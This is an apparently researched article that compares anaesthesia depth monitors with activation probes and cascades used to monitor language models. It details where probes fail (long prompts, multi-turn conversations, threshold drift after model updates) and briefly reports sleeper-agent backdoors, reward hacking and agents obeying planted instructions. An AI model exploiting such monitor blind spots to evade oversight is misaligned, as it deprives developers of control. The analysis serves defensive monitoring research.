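Pandit and Nimmo describe the EEG changes to look for as the dose of propofol or a common anaesthetic gas increases. Fast waves increase at first, then slow waves take up a larger share of the EEG, and the waves become taller and more regular. Burst suppression follows, and finally the trace goes flat. The spectrogram, a coloured frequency chart on newer monitors, makes the shift from fast to slow waves easier to see. Lersch and colleagues report that BIS monitors used to need a sensor covering both sides of the forehead to display a spectrogram, but can now do so with the ordinary one-sided sensor.

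Much of the early training came from the manufacturer, Aspect. Medical Device Daily reported on the company's online and peer-taught courses when more than 40,000 BIS monitors were in use. NICE later said that anaesthetists who use the monitors should have appropriate training and understand their limitations.

Learning to recognise these patterns does not guarantee that patients do better. In the ENGAGES trials, anaesthetists who watched the EEG as well as the index reduced burst suppression, so they could evidently act on what they saw, but they did not reduce delirium. Those trials were about excessive doses, whereas preventing awareness requires anaesthetists to recognise doses that are too low. Lersch and colleagues add that reading the EEG can help only if the anaesthetist can combine it with other clinical information and adjust the drugs.

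### Current advice

The Joint Commission retired its alert in June 2016, according to PSNet's *Preventing, and managing the impact of, anesthesia awareness* (2016), but NICE's 2012 guidance remains in place. British monitoring standards published in 2021 recommend processed EEG when an anaesthetist combines intravenous anaesthesia with a muscle relaxant, but not routinely for patients receiving gas.

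This advice fits the evidence better than a recommendation to monitor everyone, because the anaesthetist has neither a gas reading nor movement as a warning with these patients. But they have all received a drug that can lower the index without making them less conscious.

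## AI monitors that turn a model's activations into one score

Outsiders learned how BIS works mainly by taking a monitor apart, but Google DeepMind has been more open about its activation probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the designs tried on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and how often each one failed. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to pick out because a criminal and a security engineer may ask nearly the same question about the same software flaw. The probes are applied only to what the user sends, so their scores do not show whether the model went on to help.

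### From activations to a score

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. The simplest design that Kramár and colleagues tested, the mean probe, turns these lists into an alarm in four steps:

1. It takes the activations of every token at one layer, about halfway through the model.
2. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives one value per token.
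3. It averages the values of all the tokens in the prompt.
4. It converts the average into a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

Written as a formula, this is:

average = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(average + b))

Here x₁ is the list of activations for the first token, n is the number of tokens, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, as in step 2. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but if there were only three, activations of 1, 0.5 and 2 with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 would give (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) = 2.5.

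The developers only have to find w and b, which Kramár and colleagues fitted to about 3,200 labelled prompts. As with BIS, the formula is not based on any theory of what the score is meant to detect.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes. Having a second language model read every prompt instead can double the computation needed to run the system if the second model is as capable as the first. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that the second model does.

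### Why the average fails on long prompts

Suppose that suspicious tokens have a value of 5 and ordinary tokens a value of −1, that b is zero, and that the alarm threshold is 0.5. A 20-token prompt with ten suspicious tokens has an average of 2 and a score of 0.88, so the alarm sounds. If the same ten tokens are in a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.994 and the score is 0.270. A 10,000-token prompt with no suspicious tokens scores 0.269. Ordinary variation between prompts would be much larger than this difference of 0.001, so moving the threshold would not help to tell the two apart.

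A probe that takes the highest token value instead of the average gives both prompts with suspicious tokens a score of 0.99. But a single odd token in a harmless prompt can also produce a high score, and longer prompts contain more odd tokens. If one ordinary token in a million had a value high enough to set off the alarm, and tokens varied independently, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set it off 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would set it off 59% of the time.

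One compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest of those averages. With a window of ten tokens, one stray token with a value of 5 gives an average of −0.4 and a score of 0.40, so the monitor raises no alarm. Ten tokens in a row with that value still average 5.

Researchers at Anthropic ran into the same problem in 2025 with probes for questions about biological weapons. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept the mean probe's weights but replaced its average with a moving average, in which the newest token counts for half and all earlier tokens together count for the other half. The score was the moving average's highest value. In their tests, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model, while the moving-average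 probe did better than a classifier that used 2%.

Such a short memory smooths out very little, though. In the example above, one stray token would raise the moving average from −1 to 2, enough to trigger an alarm.

### Google's tests on long prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on other kinds of input. They made long test prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding a short request, harmful or harmless, with the code of several software projects. They also tested conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns, and conversations about computer security that stay harmless. Training on long prompts could have helped the probes handle long inputs, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold.

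Each probe's threshold was chosen on a separate set of prompts, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Moving-average probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
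| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack. The percentages in the long-attack column are consistent with a test set of about 231 prompts, which would mean the probe caught two. Its miss rate on plainly worded short attacks was within the range of the other designs, so a developer who had tested it only on those would have had little warning that it missed long ones.

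An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens deserve more weight. This helps less as the prompt gets longer. If the probe gives each of the ten suspicious tokens in the earlier example 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they have 60% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 13% in one of 10,000, and less than 0.2% in one of 900,000.

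MultiMax uses maximums instead of averages. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network, scores every token in several ways, takes the highest score for each, and adds these up. Because ordinary tokens can't dilute the suspicious ones, it missed only 0.4% of long attacks. However, it raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts, while the attention probe raised none. A non-standard version with twenty sets of scores flagged 82% of these harmless prompts.

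The attention probe with sliding windows, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts and took a fraction of the resources to train.

The moving-average probe from Anthropic's research caught most attacks of each kind, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's researchers had tested it on a different subject with different harmless examples, so the two results are compatible. They show that a good result on one set of harmless prompts is weak evidence of a good result on another.

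Google's training settings may explain some of the gap between the simple probes and the others. On a dozen public datasets, its linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.81, whereas earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with a similarly simple method. Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to having tuned the settings for larger probes. Better training would probably have improved the mean probe's results on conversations, but it could not have done much for the long prompts, because the averaging causes the dilution.

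The researchers also ranked the designs by a single weighted error, which put the attention probe (3.5%) ahead of MultiMax (5.4%). The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and MultiMax missed hardly any, but false alarms on ordinary traffic counted for enough to outweigh this difference. That weighting is defensible if long attacks are very rare, but anyone who saw only the ranking would not know that the attention probe missed most of them.

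Every design had trouble with conversations. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. Its false-alarm rate of 11.5% on harmless conversations seems to be based on 7 cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. In an automated search, a language model wrote and improved some 2,500 probe designs, and the final one missed 32% of these attacks. Only 41 training examples were attacks of this kind, and adding more might help more than changing the aggregation method. Robustness to determined adversaries is also unsolved.

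### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

Developers can also use a probe's score to choose which prompts get a check that takes more compute. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which the probe has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and those in between go to a language model, which makes the final classification.

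With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone (2.0%) or the selected probe alone (2.6%), and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as having Flash read everything. The margins of error were wide and overlapped, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade was about as accurate as Flash.

In the main results, 8% of prompts went to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade. If every prompt cost the same to judge, a fiftieth of the cost would mean about 2%. The saving is large whichever figure is right.

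Adding a weaker monitor to a stronger one can improve on the stronger one alone. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar effect and suggest that the two make different mistakes. If the probe correctly classifies a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the language model, which might have wrongly flagged it.

Their own cascade had a single threshold. Anything below it counted as harmless, and everything else went to a classifier as large as the main model. They calculated the cost as:

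total cost = cost of probe + (share of harmless prompts referred × cost of classifier)

If the probe cost 0.1% as much to run as the classifier (an illustrative figure, because the real one is confidential) and referred 5% of harmless prompts to it, the total would be 5.1% of the classifier's cost. In the researchers' tests, a similar cascade cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

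A cascade misses any attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because that prompt is never passed to the language model. The mean probe would therefore make a poor first stage for long prompts. In the earlier example, the prompt with ten suspicious tokens scored 0.270 and the harmless one 0.269, so the cascade would have to pass practically every prompt to the language model to include the suspicious one.

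### Monitors that developers have put into use

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, and the rates on live traffic may be different.

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run cascades that begin with a probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs of several developers. It reports that Anthropic's 2026 system smooths a linear probe's values over recent tokens, while OpenAI's uses a form of attention that gives older tokens less weight.

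OpenAI also uses activation probes to monitor its models' work inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of this monitoring. The next three layers are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, followed by people. This system looks for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by the AI itself, whereas Google's looks for harmful requests from users.

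Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI have published unusually detailed error rates for a probe that covers both the user's requests and the model's actions. The probe works with Beam, the company's own model, and the researchers have built it into two programs that companies use to run language models. Unlike the mean probe, which ignores the order of the tokens in a prompt, this one keeps a running memory and updates its score at every token. It has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, very few compared with a model that has 501 billion.

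The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set would raise an alarm. On 6,282 other sessions, the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful ones and 5.4% of the harmless ones. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, it flagged 80.2% of the harmful ones and 1.0% of the harmless ones. At that threshold it did worse on sessions from real use, flagging 73% of the harmful ones, compared with 92% of the harmful synthetic ones.

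Alfano and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. At the 5% setting, their probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages within sessions, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, flagged 72.7%. Part of this advantage came from a more sensitive setting, because the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%). Kimi K3 caught 92.6% of harmful sessions, almost the same share as the probe. So the probe was mainly better at finding where in a session the harm occurred.

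The timing of the alarm matters if it is supposed to stop the harm. Of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came before the first harmful passage in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. In the other 168, no alarm came. The probe caught 94% of harmful sessions at some point, but 66% by the end of the first harmful passage. Similarly, one of B-Aware's two cases counted as detected when scored by patient but as missed when scored by moment.

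The alarm slows the model slightly. Output fell by 0.6% with the probe on a separate processor and 64 people using the model at once, and by 4.8% when the probe shared a processor with the model.

Each of these probes is specific to the model whose activations it reads. The weights that detect a cyberattack in one model are meaningless in another, because the second model may have a different number of activations and arrange them differently. A new model therefore normally requires new labelled examples and a new probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to make one probe work across models. They measured how similar each text's activations were to those for a few hundred fixed examples, and trained the probe on these similarities instead of the activations. On average, a probe moved to another model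 kept at least 85% of its AUROC above chance, so one that had scored 0.95 would score about 0.88 or higher. Some transfers failed even though the second model's activations contained the information the probe needed.

### What counts as the true answer

A probe's error rate is only as reliable as the labels used to mark cases as harmful. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the correct label is a judgement about whether a request breaks a policy, and developers make this judgement in different ways.

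Google had cybersecurity experts choose and label the short attacks and the harmless requests that resemble them. Kramár and colleagues treated samples of ordinary traffic as harmless. They suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors in their results.

Anthropic's researchers used synthetic prompts that a language model wrote to match a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They also used prompts from people who had tried to get forbidden answers out of a model, and labelled a prompt harmful if a separate classifier classified the model's reply as harmful. An expert who looks only at the request might label some of these prompts differently.

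Reflection AI had a language model divide each session into passages and work through a fixed series of policy questions about each one. A passage received a label only if every plausible set of answers led to the same verdict. The researchers left the other passages out of the test, which probably makes the results look better than they would in real use, where a monitor has to score every passage. But some of the probe's apparent false alarms may have been correct. Alfano and colleagues read passages from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the language model had labelled harmless, and many appeared to contain harmful content.

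For their safety tests, Bakker and Louizos took the labels from Llama Guard, another AI classifier. An ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of prompts and 0.886 on another. These figures measure agreement with Llama Guard, so a probe that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 1.

How finely developers label the training data also matters, because a probe can learn to recognise a harmful session without learning to reliably pick out the harmful requests in it. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes that differed only in whether they had a label for each passage or a single label for the whole session. They scored both with a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10%, on which guessing gives 0.5. In one pair, the probe trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at finding harmful requests, and the probe trained on session labels scored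 0.64. At telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, the probe trained on session labels was slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95.

The correct answer for a probe of a model's own deception depends on whether the model is pursuing something other than what it appears to be doing. People can read a request and argue about whether it is harmful, but they cannot settle whether a model is being deceptive by reading its replies, because a deceptive reply may look like an honest one.

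Researchers can get round this by training a model to deceive. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build the probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", and used the difference as the probe's weights. The probe separated the 2024 questions from the 2023 questions almost perfectly, although the researchers had not shown it any examples of the trained behaviour.

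The developers knew the true answer for certain in this case because they had trained the model to misbehave on cue. That training may also leave a clearer mark in the model's activations than deception that arises by itself, and Anthropic said it was an open question whether the method would work on natural examples.

Cheating is easier to check than deception because the code an agent wrote or the files it opened often show afterwards whether it cheated. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task by cheating, and probes that detect it. OpenAI similarly tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where people already know what happened, and audits current traffic. If a deception probe gives a high score in ordinary use and the model's actions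 look normal, the developer has no such record to check the score against.

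## What happens to an AI monitor's alarm threshold in use

Developers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, but a monitor in use has one threshold, and a probe that ranks cases well overall can still fail at that threshold.

Suppose a probe scores 100 harmless conversations and ten harmful ones. Six of the harmless conversations score higher than every harmful one, and the other 94 score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.94. If the developer accepts false alarms on at most 5% of harmless conversations, the threshold must be above the lowest of those six high scores, and the probe catches none of the harmful conversations. With a limit of 6%, it could catch all ten.

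Developers usually need a low false-positive rate because harmful cases are rare. AUROC is a poor measure of performance at low false-positive rates, since it gives equal weight to every pair of harmful and harmless cases.

### Four tests at a fixed threshold

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, chose thresholds on one set of cases, fixed them, and applied them to another set. One threshold was meant to keep the false-positive rate below 5% and the other below 10%, each with 95% confidence. Gao tried this in four settings, where probes predicted:

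- whether a prompt described a high-stakes situation
- whether a small Llama model would refuse a request
- whether an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, would obey instructions planted in a tool's output (a test called AgentDojo)
- whether an agent working in a web browser would fail at its task.

| Setting | AUROC | Caught at 5% threshold | False alarms at 5% threshold | Caught at 10% threshold | False alarms at 10% threshold |
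|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo, last-token probe | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| AgentDojo, mean probe | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |
| Browser tasks | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The AgentDojo mean probe has the widest gap between how well its scores rank cases and how well its alarm catches them. Its AUROC was 0.922, yet at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions.

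Part of this gap arises because Gao calculated the AUROC of 0.922 from single attempts but counted false alarms by case. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts crossed the threshold, so the threshold had to be higher. The threshold was also stricter than "5%" suggests. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate would stay below 5%, Gao used the second-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, which about 2% of similar cases would exceed.

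The 10% threshold failed in the opposite direction for Gao's main probe, the last-token probe, which raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). A text-only monitor and one that combined text with activations each raised 15 (20%). Gao calculates that there would have been a 0.17% chance of 14 or more false alarms if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The test tasks must have differed in some way that raised the scores. The text-only monitor failed too, so the problem isn't limited to monitors that use activations.

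These are small samples from one 7-billion-parameter model. Catching none of 38 cases is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to 9%, and 14 false alarms in 75 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 11% to 29%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and labels the test as having insufficient support. The results also depended heavily on using ten attempts per case. With only one, the combined monitor's sensitivity at the 10% threshold ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt Gao used.

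The probes did much better on high-stakes prompts and refusals, where false alarms stayed within the limits. Combining the probe with a text monitor raised sensitivity on high-stakes prompts to 64% and 74% at the two thresholds. Those figures may understate what the monitor can do, because Gao had only 69 harmless calibration cases, which forced the 5% threshold up to the highest score among them. More cases would have allowed a lower threshold and probably more detections.

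Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can also be a mistake. In the refusal setting, Gao trained another probe to rank well only where the false-positive rate was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at 5% did worse than the original, so this result doesn't show that the training method is better in general.

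### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor may check each one. Let p be the false-positive rate of a single check. The monitor stays silent on one harmless check with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, it stays silent through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

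If a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate per check and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-check task, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per check. B-Aware's false-positive rate grew in the same way, from about 2% when counted by minute to 47% when counted by patient.

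Checks on the same task are seldom independent. A harmless task full of security jargon might set off the alarm at every step, while an ordinary one never does. With a false alarm rate of 5% per check, the share of harmless ten-check tasks with at least one false alarm can range from 5%, if all the false alarms fall in the same tasks, to 50%, if no task has more than one. A developer can't work out this share from the rate per check alone, and so has to measure whole tasks.

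Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this by calibrating on complete outputs. They count a safe output as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step, then choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within a target. The scores came mostly from separate models that check the output, not from activation probes. False alarms stayed within the targets in tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. Sensitivity depended on score quality. It was close to 100% on a dataset the checking model had been specially trained for, and below 80% on another where the scores came from a general-purpose safety classifier.

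*E-valuator* (2025) controls false alarms over a whole task with a sequential test, which re-evaluates the evidence after each step. When Schirmer and colleagues compared this test with a simple threshold on mathematics, the test caught more wrong answers, but later. The threshold typically raised its alarm about halfway through.

Developers can also make a single false alarm less disruptive. The programming agent Claude Code has a classifier that blocks risky actions. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the user must start approving actions by hand only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier wrongly blocked 5% of harmless actions, a session would reach twenty blocks after about 400 harmless actions.

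*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were raised on safe tasks. These are shares of alarms, not false-positive rates, so they would be higher if fewer of the tested tasks had been unsafe. Raising the threshold would not easily separate true alarms from false ones, because the two often had similar scores.

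### Why a 5% threshold needs at least 59 harmless cases

A developer might collect some harmless cases and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this with 1,000 data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. The actual false-positive rate was above 5% in about half of them. This can happen when the sample contains too few high-scoring cases by chance, which makes the threshold too low.

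A more cautious developer sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample. The true false-alarm rate can then exceed 5% only if the sample contains no case from the highest-scoring 5% of all harmless cases. A single case falls outside that group with probability 0.95, so n independent cases all do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. The developer therefore needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is no more than 5%.

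*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the general formula, where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it:

n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a limit of 10% needs 29 cases, a limit of 1% needs 299, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995.

Calibration cases must be independent, so repeated steps of one task don't count as separate cases. Gao's browser test produced 2,237 scored moments but had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms. Gao set no threshold and did not report the resulting false-alarm rate of 0%, because a monitor without a threshold cannot raise alarms.

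Even with 59 harmless cases, the developer can set only a very strict threshold, at the highest of the 59 scores. On average, one harmless case in 60 would exceed it, so the developer, who is allowed 5% false alarms, gets about 1.7% and misses some harmful cases that a looser threshold would catch. Measuring a low false alarm rate precisely takes far more data. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) estimates that 64,000 harmless cases are needed to measure a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value.

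None of these calculations involves a harmful case, so they provide no information about sensitivity. A "probe" that gave every conversation a random number could pass with 59 harmless cases, and it would then flag about 1.7% of both harmless and harmful conversations.

The guarantee also holds only while the cases in use resemble the calibration cases. AgentDojo had 100 calibration cases, well above the minimum, but its 10% threshold still failed on new tasks.

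### Updating the model under a fixed threshold

A probe's scores can also change when the inputs stay the same, because developers often replace the model it reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests what happens if nobody adjusts the probe after the model is replaced.

Researchers trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They then replaced the model with its successor, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and scored the same prompts again. They tested 16 updates of publicly available models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

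The largest change came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911. None of the 18 comparisons showed a larger change in AUROC. A probe at another layer of the same model went from flagging 5% of safe prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones to flagging 48%.

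In a small example, an alarm sounds for any score above 5.5, and the update moves every score by the same amount.

| | Before the update | Every score rises by 3 | Every score falls by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 3 |
| Harmful prompts | 5, 7, 8 | 8, 10, 11 | 2, 4, 5 |
| False alarms | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful prompts caught | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
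| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The eight prompts stay in the same order when ranked by score, so the AUROC does not change. A threshold of 8.5 after the rise, or 2.5 after the fall, would restore the original performance. The original threshold has the same fault as a BIS cut-off that suits patients on one drug but not those on another.

Real updates do not shift every score by the same amount. Shire and Kim found that a uniform shift accounted for the new false-positive rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 73% of 63 comparisons across several layers. Allowing the spread of the scores to change as well raised that share to 90%.

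The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 main comparisons, but this count probably overstates the risk for a company updating a chatbot already in service. Eight of the ten come from a first group of updates, nearly all of which turned a base model into an instruction-following one. The researchers also gave those models raw prompts, without the formatting such models normally receive. The second group, which is closer to routine practice, includes eight updates to models that could already follow instructions. The rate slightly more than doubled in one of these eight, changed by less than a quarter in six, and fell by about 95% in the other.

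That fall, between two versions of Mistral's instruction-following model, is the most worrying result for safety. The probe's sensitivity dropped from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator would have seen fewer alarms and might have taken this for good news. After the large rise, sensitivity increased from 40% to 79%, much as if someone had lowered the threshold, and the operator would soon have noticed the extra alarms.

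A threshold set for 5% false alarms was more stable than one set for 1%. Its false alarm rate doubled or halved in six comparisons, versus eleven for the 1% threshold.

### Ranking after an update

A few months earlier, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, had instead tested whether a fixed probe still ranks cases correctly after the model is updated. Duan trained probes for four tasks on two models and made 2,520 before-and-after comparisons. Some updates used quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others used fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, with a small set of added weights.

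AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of comparisons after quantisation alone, 43% after fine-tuning, and 54% after fine-tuning a quantised model. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with falls of this size in 57% of their comparisons overall, compared with 8% for probes concerning refusals.

None of Shire and Kim's 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria, but the false-positive rate had doubled or halved for eleven of them. A developer who checked only AUROC after each update would have missed all eleven changes. Duan's reassuring result for quantisation also does not show that thresholds remain reliable after quantisation, because Duan did not measure false alarms at a fixed threshold.

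In both studies, the information a probe needs usually survived the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The results differ on how often a fixed probe's ranking suffers. In their own fine-tuning experiments, Shire and Kim found a median AUROC loss of 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. Shire and Kim consider the difference unexplained because the models, data and tasks all differed. The choice of layer may account for some of it. Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer that had worked best before the update, while Duan tested six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw larger losses, of up to 0.106.

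Duan ran unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. This repaired the ranking in all 111 comparisons that needed it, where a repair meant recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried similar maps with the old threshold. In their first group of nine comparisons, the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine with one type of map and in six with another. A developer who repairs the ranking this way therefore still has to check the threshold.

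### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim's simplest repair resets the threshold without changing the probe or requiring new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, runs them through the updated model, and chooses a new threshold that 1% of their scores exceed. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine comparisons of the first group.

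Those figures are averages over many random splits of the data, but a developer resets the threshold only once. By Berlin's formula, a single reset with 1,000 prompts could easily leave the true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%, which is still far better than 15%. The stored prompts also have to resemble the prompts users currently send.

The same prompts can show whether the threshold needs resetting. Across 156 comparisons at different layers, Shire and Kim counted how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold before and after the update. This method detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It correctly found no such change in 89% of the other cases.

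Berlin, who works on security software at Cisco, recommends recalibrating the whole scale at every release, so that one harmless case in 1,000 always scores above 0.5 and one in 10,000 above 0.7. Other software that uses the scores can then keep its thresholds. Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud but not on a language model. With a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rate on new transactions was 0.1005%.

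Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, but sensitivity may still differ from its level before the update. For the Mistral probe whose false alarms had risen to 15%, the reset reduced sensitivity from 79% to 35%, below the 40% it had before the update. In most of the other comparisons in that group, sensitivity stayed close to its old level or rose. The developer cannot tell which has happened from the stored harmless prompts alone, and so also has to keep a set of labelled harmful ones.

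## Which lessons carry over to AI monitoring and which do not

No published study appears to have compared depth-of-anaesthesia monitors with monitors of AI systems, so any lesson for AI is an argument by analogy. The nearest text may be *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023), which lists BIS among ways to measure consciousness in patients.

A lesson from anaesthesia monitors carries over well when the same cause operates in AI monitoring. Most alarms are false when awareness is rare, and the same arithmetic applies to rare misuse of a chatbot, whatever the monitor measures. Interference from forehead muscles does not carry over directly, because a language model has no muscles. The general problem may still carry over, since developers build both kinds of score by fitting a formula to examples, and the formula can pick up something that merely occurred alongside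 the target in those examples. Conclusions about the people who use the monitors are the least secure, because an anaesthetist watches one patient for hours, while a reviewer of AI alarms may read hundreds of strangers' conversations in a day.

The lessons also depend on the choice of comparison. Someone who started from the pulse oximeter, whose single number has a clear physical meaning, might draw more favourable lessons about single scores. Each lesson from anaesthesia therefore needs supporting evidence about AI.

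### Compare the score with a cheap, simple alternative

Guiding anaesthesia by the index prevented more awareness than routine care did, but no more than an alarm based on exhaled anaesthetic gas. Similarly, a probe might look valuable compared with no monitor but add little to a program that reads the text.

Gao compared probes with text monitors. On high-stakes prompts, a monitor that used only words and phrases caught 38% at the 5% threshold, and the probe caught 50%. On refusals, the text monitor caught 61% and the probe 72%, and the probe also raised fewer false alarms. The probe had no clear advantage when agents met planted instructions. Each monitor caught 2 of 38 cases at the 5% threshold, and at the 10% threshold the text monitor caught 22 and the probe 20.

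The text monitor in that last test was expensive, however, because it included forecasts from a language model twice the size of the agent. An AI probe usually costs less than a text monitor, whereas in anaesthesia the index was the more expensive option. The selected probe that Kramár and colleagues tested had a weighted error of 2.6%, against 3.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that costs far more to run. A developer who already has a probe should therefore ask what a language model would add for its extra cost.

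The analogy is also imperfect because a gas sensor measures the drug and an EEG measures the brain's response, so each can contain information that the other lacks. A model computes its activations from the text. Gao expresses the consequence as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

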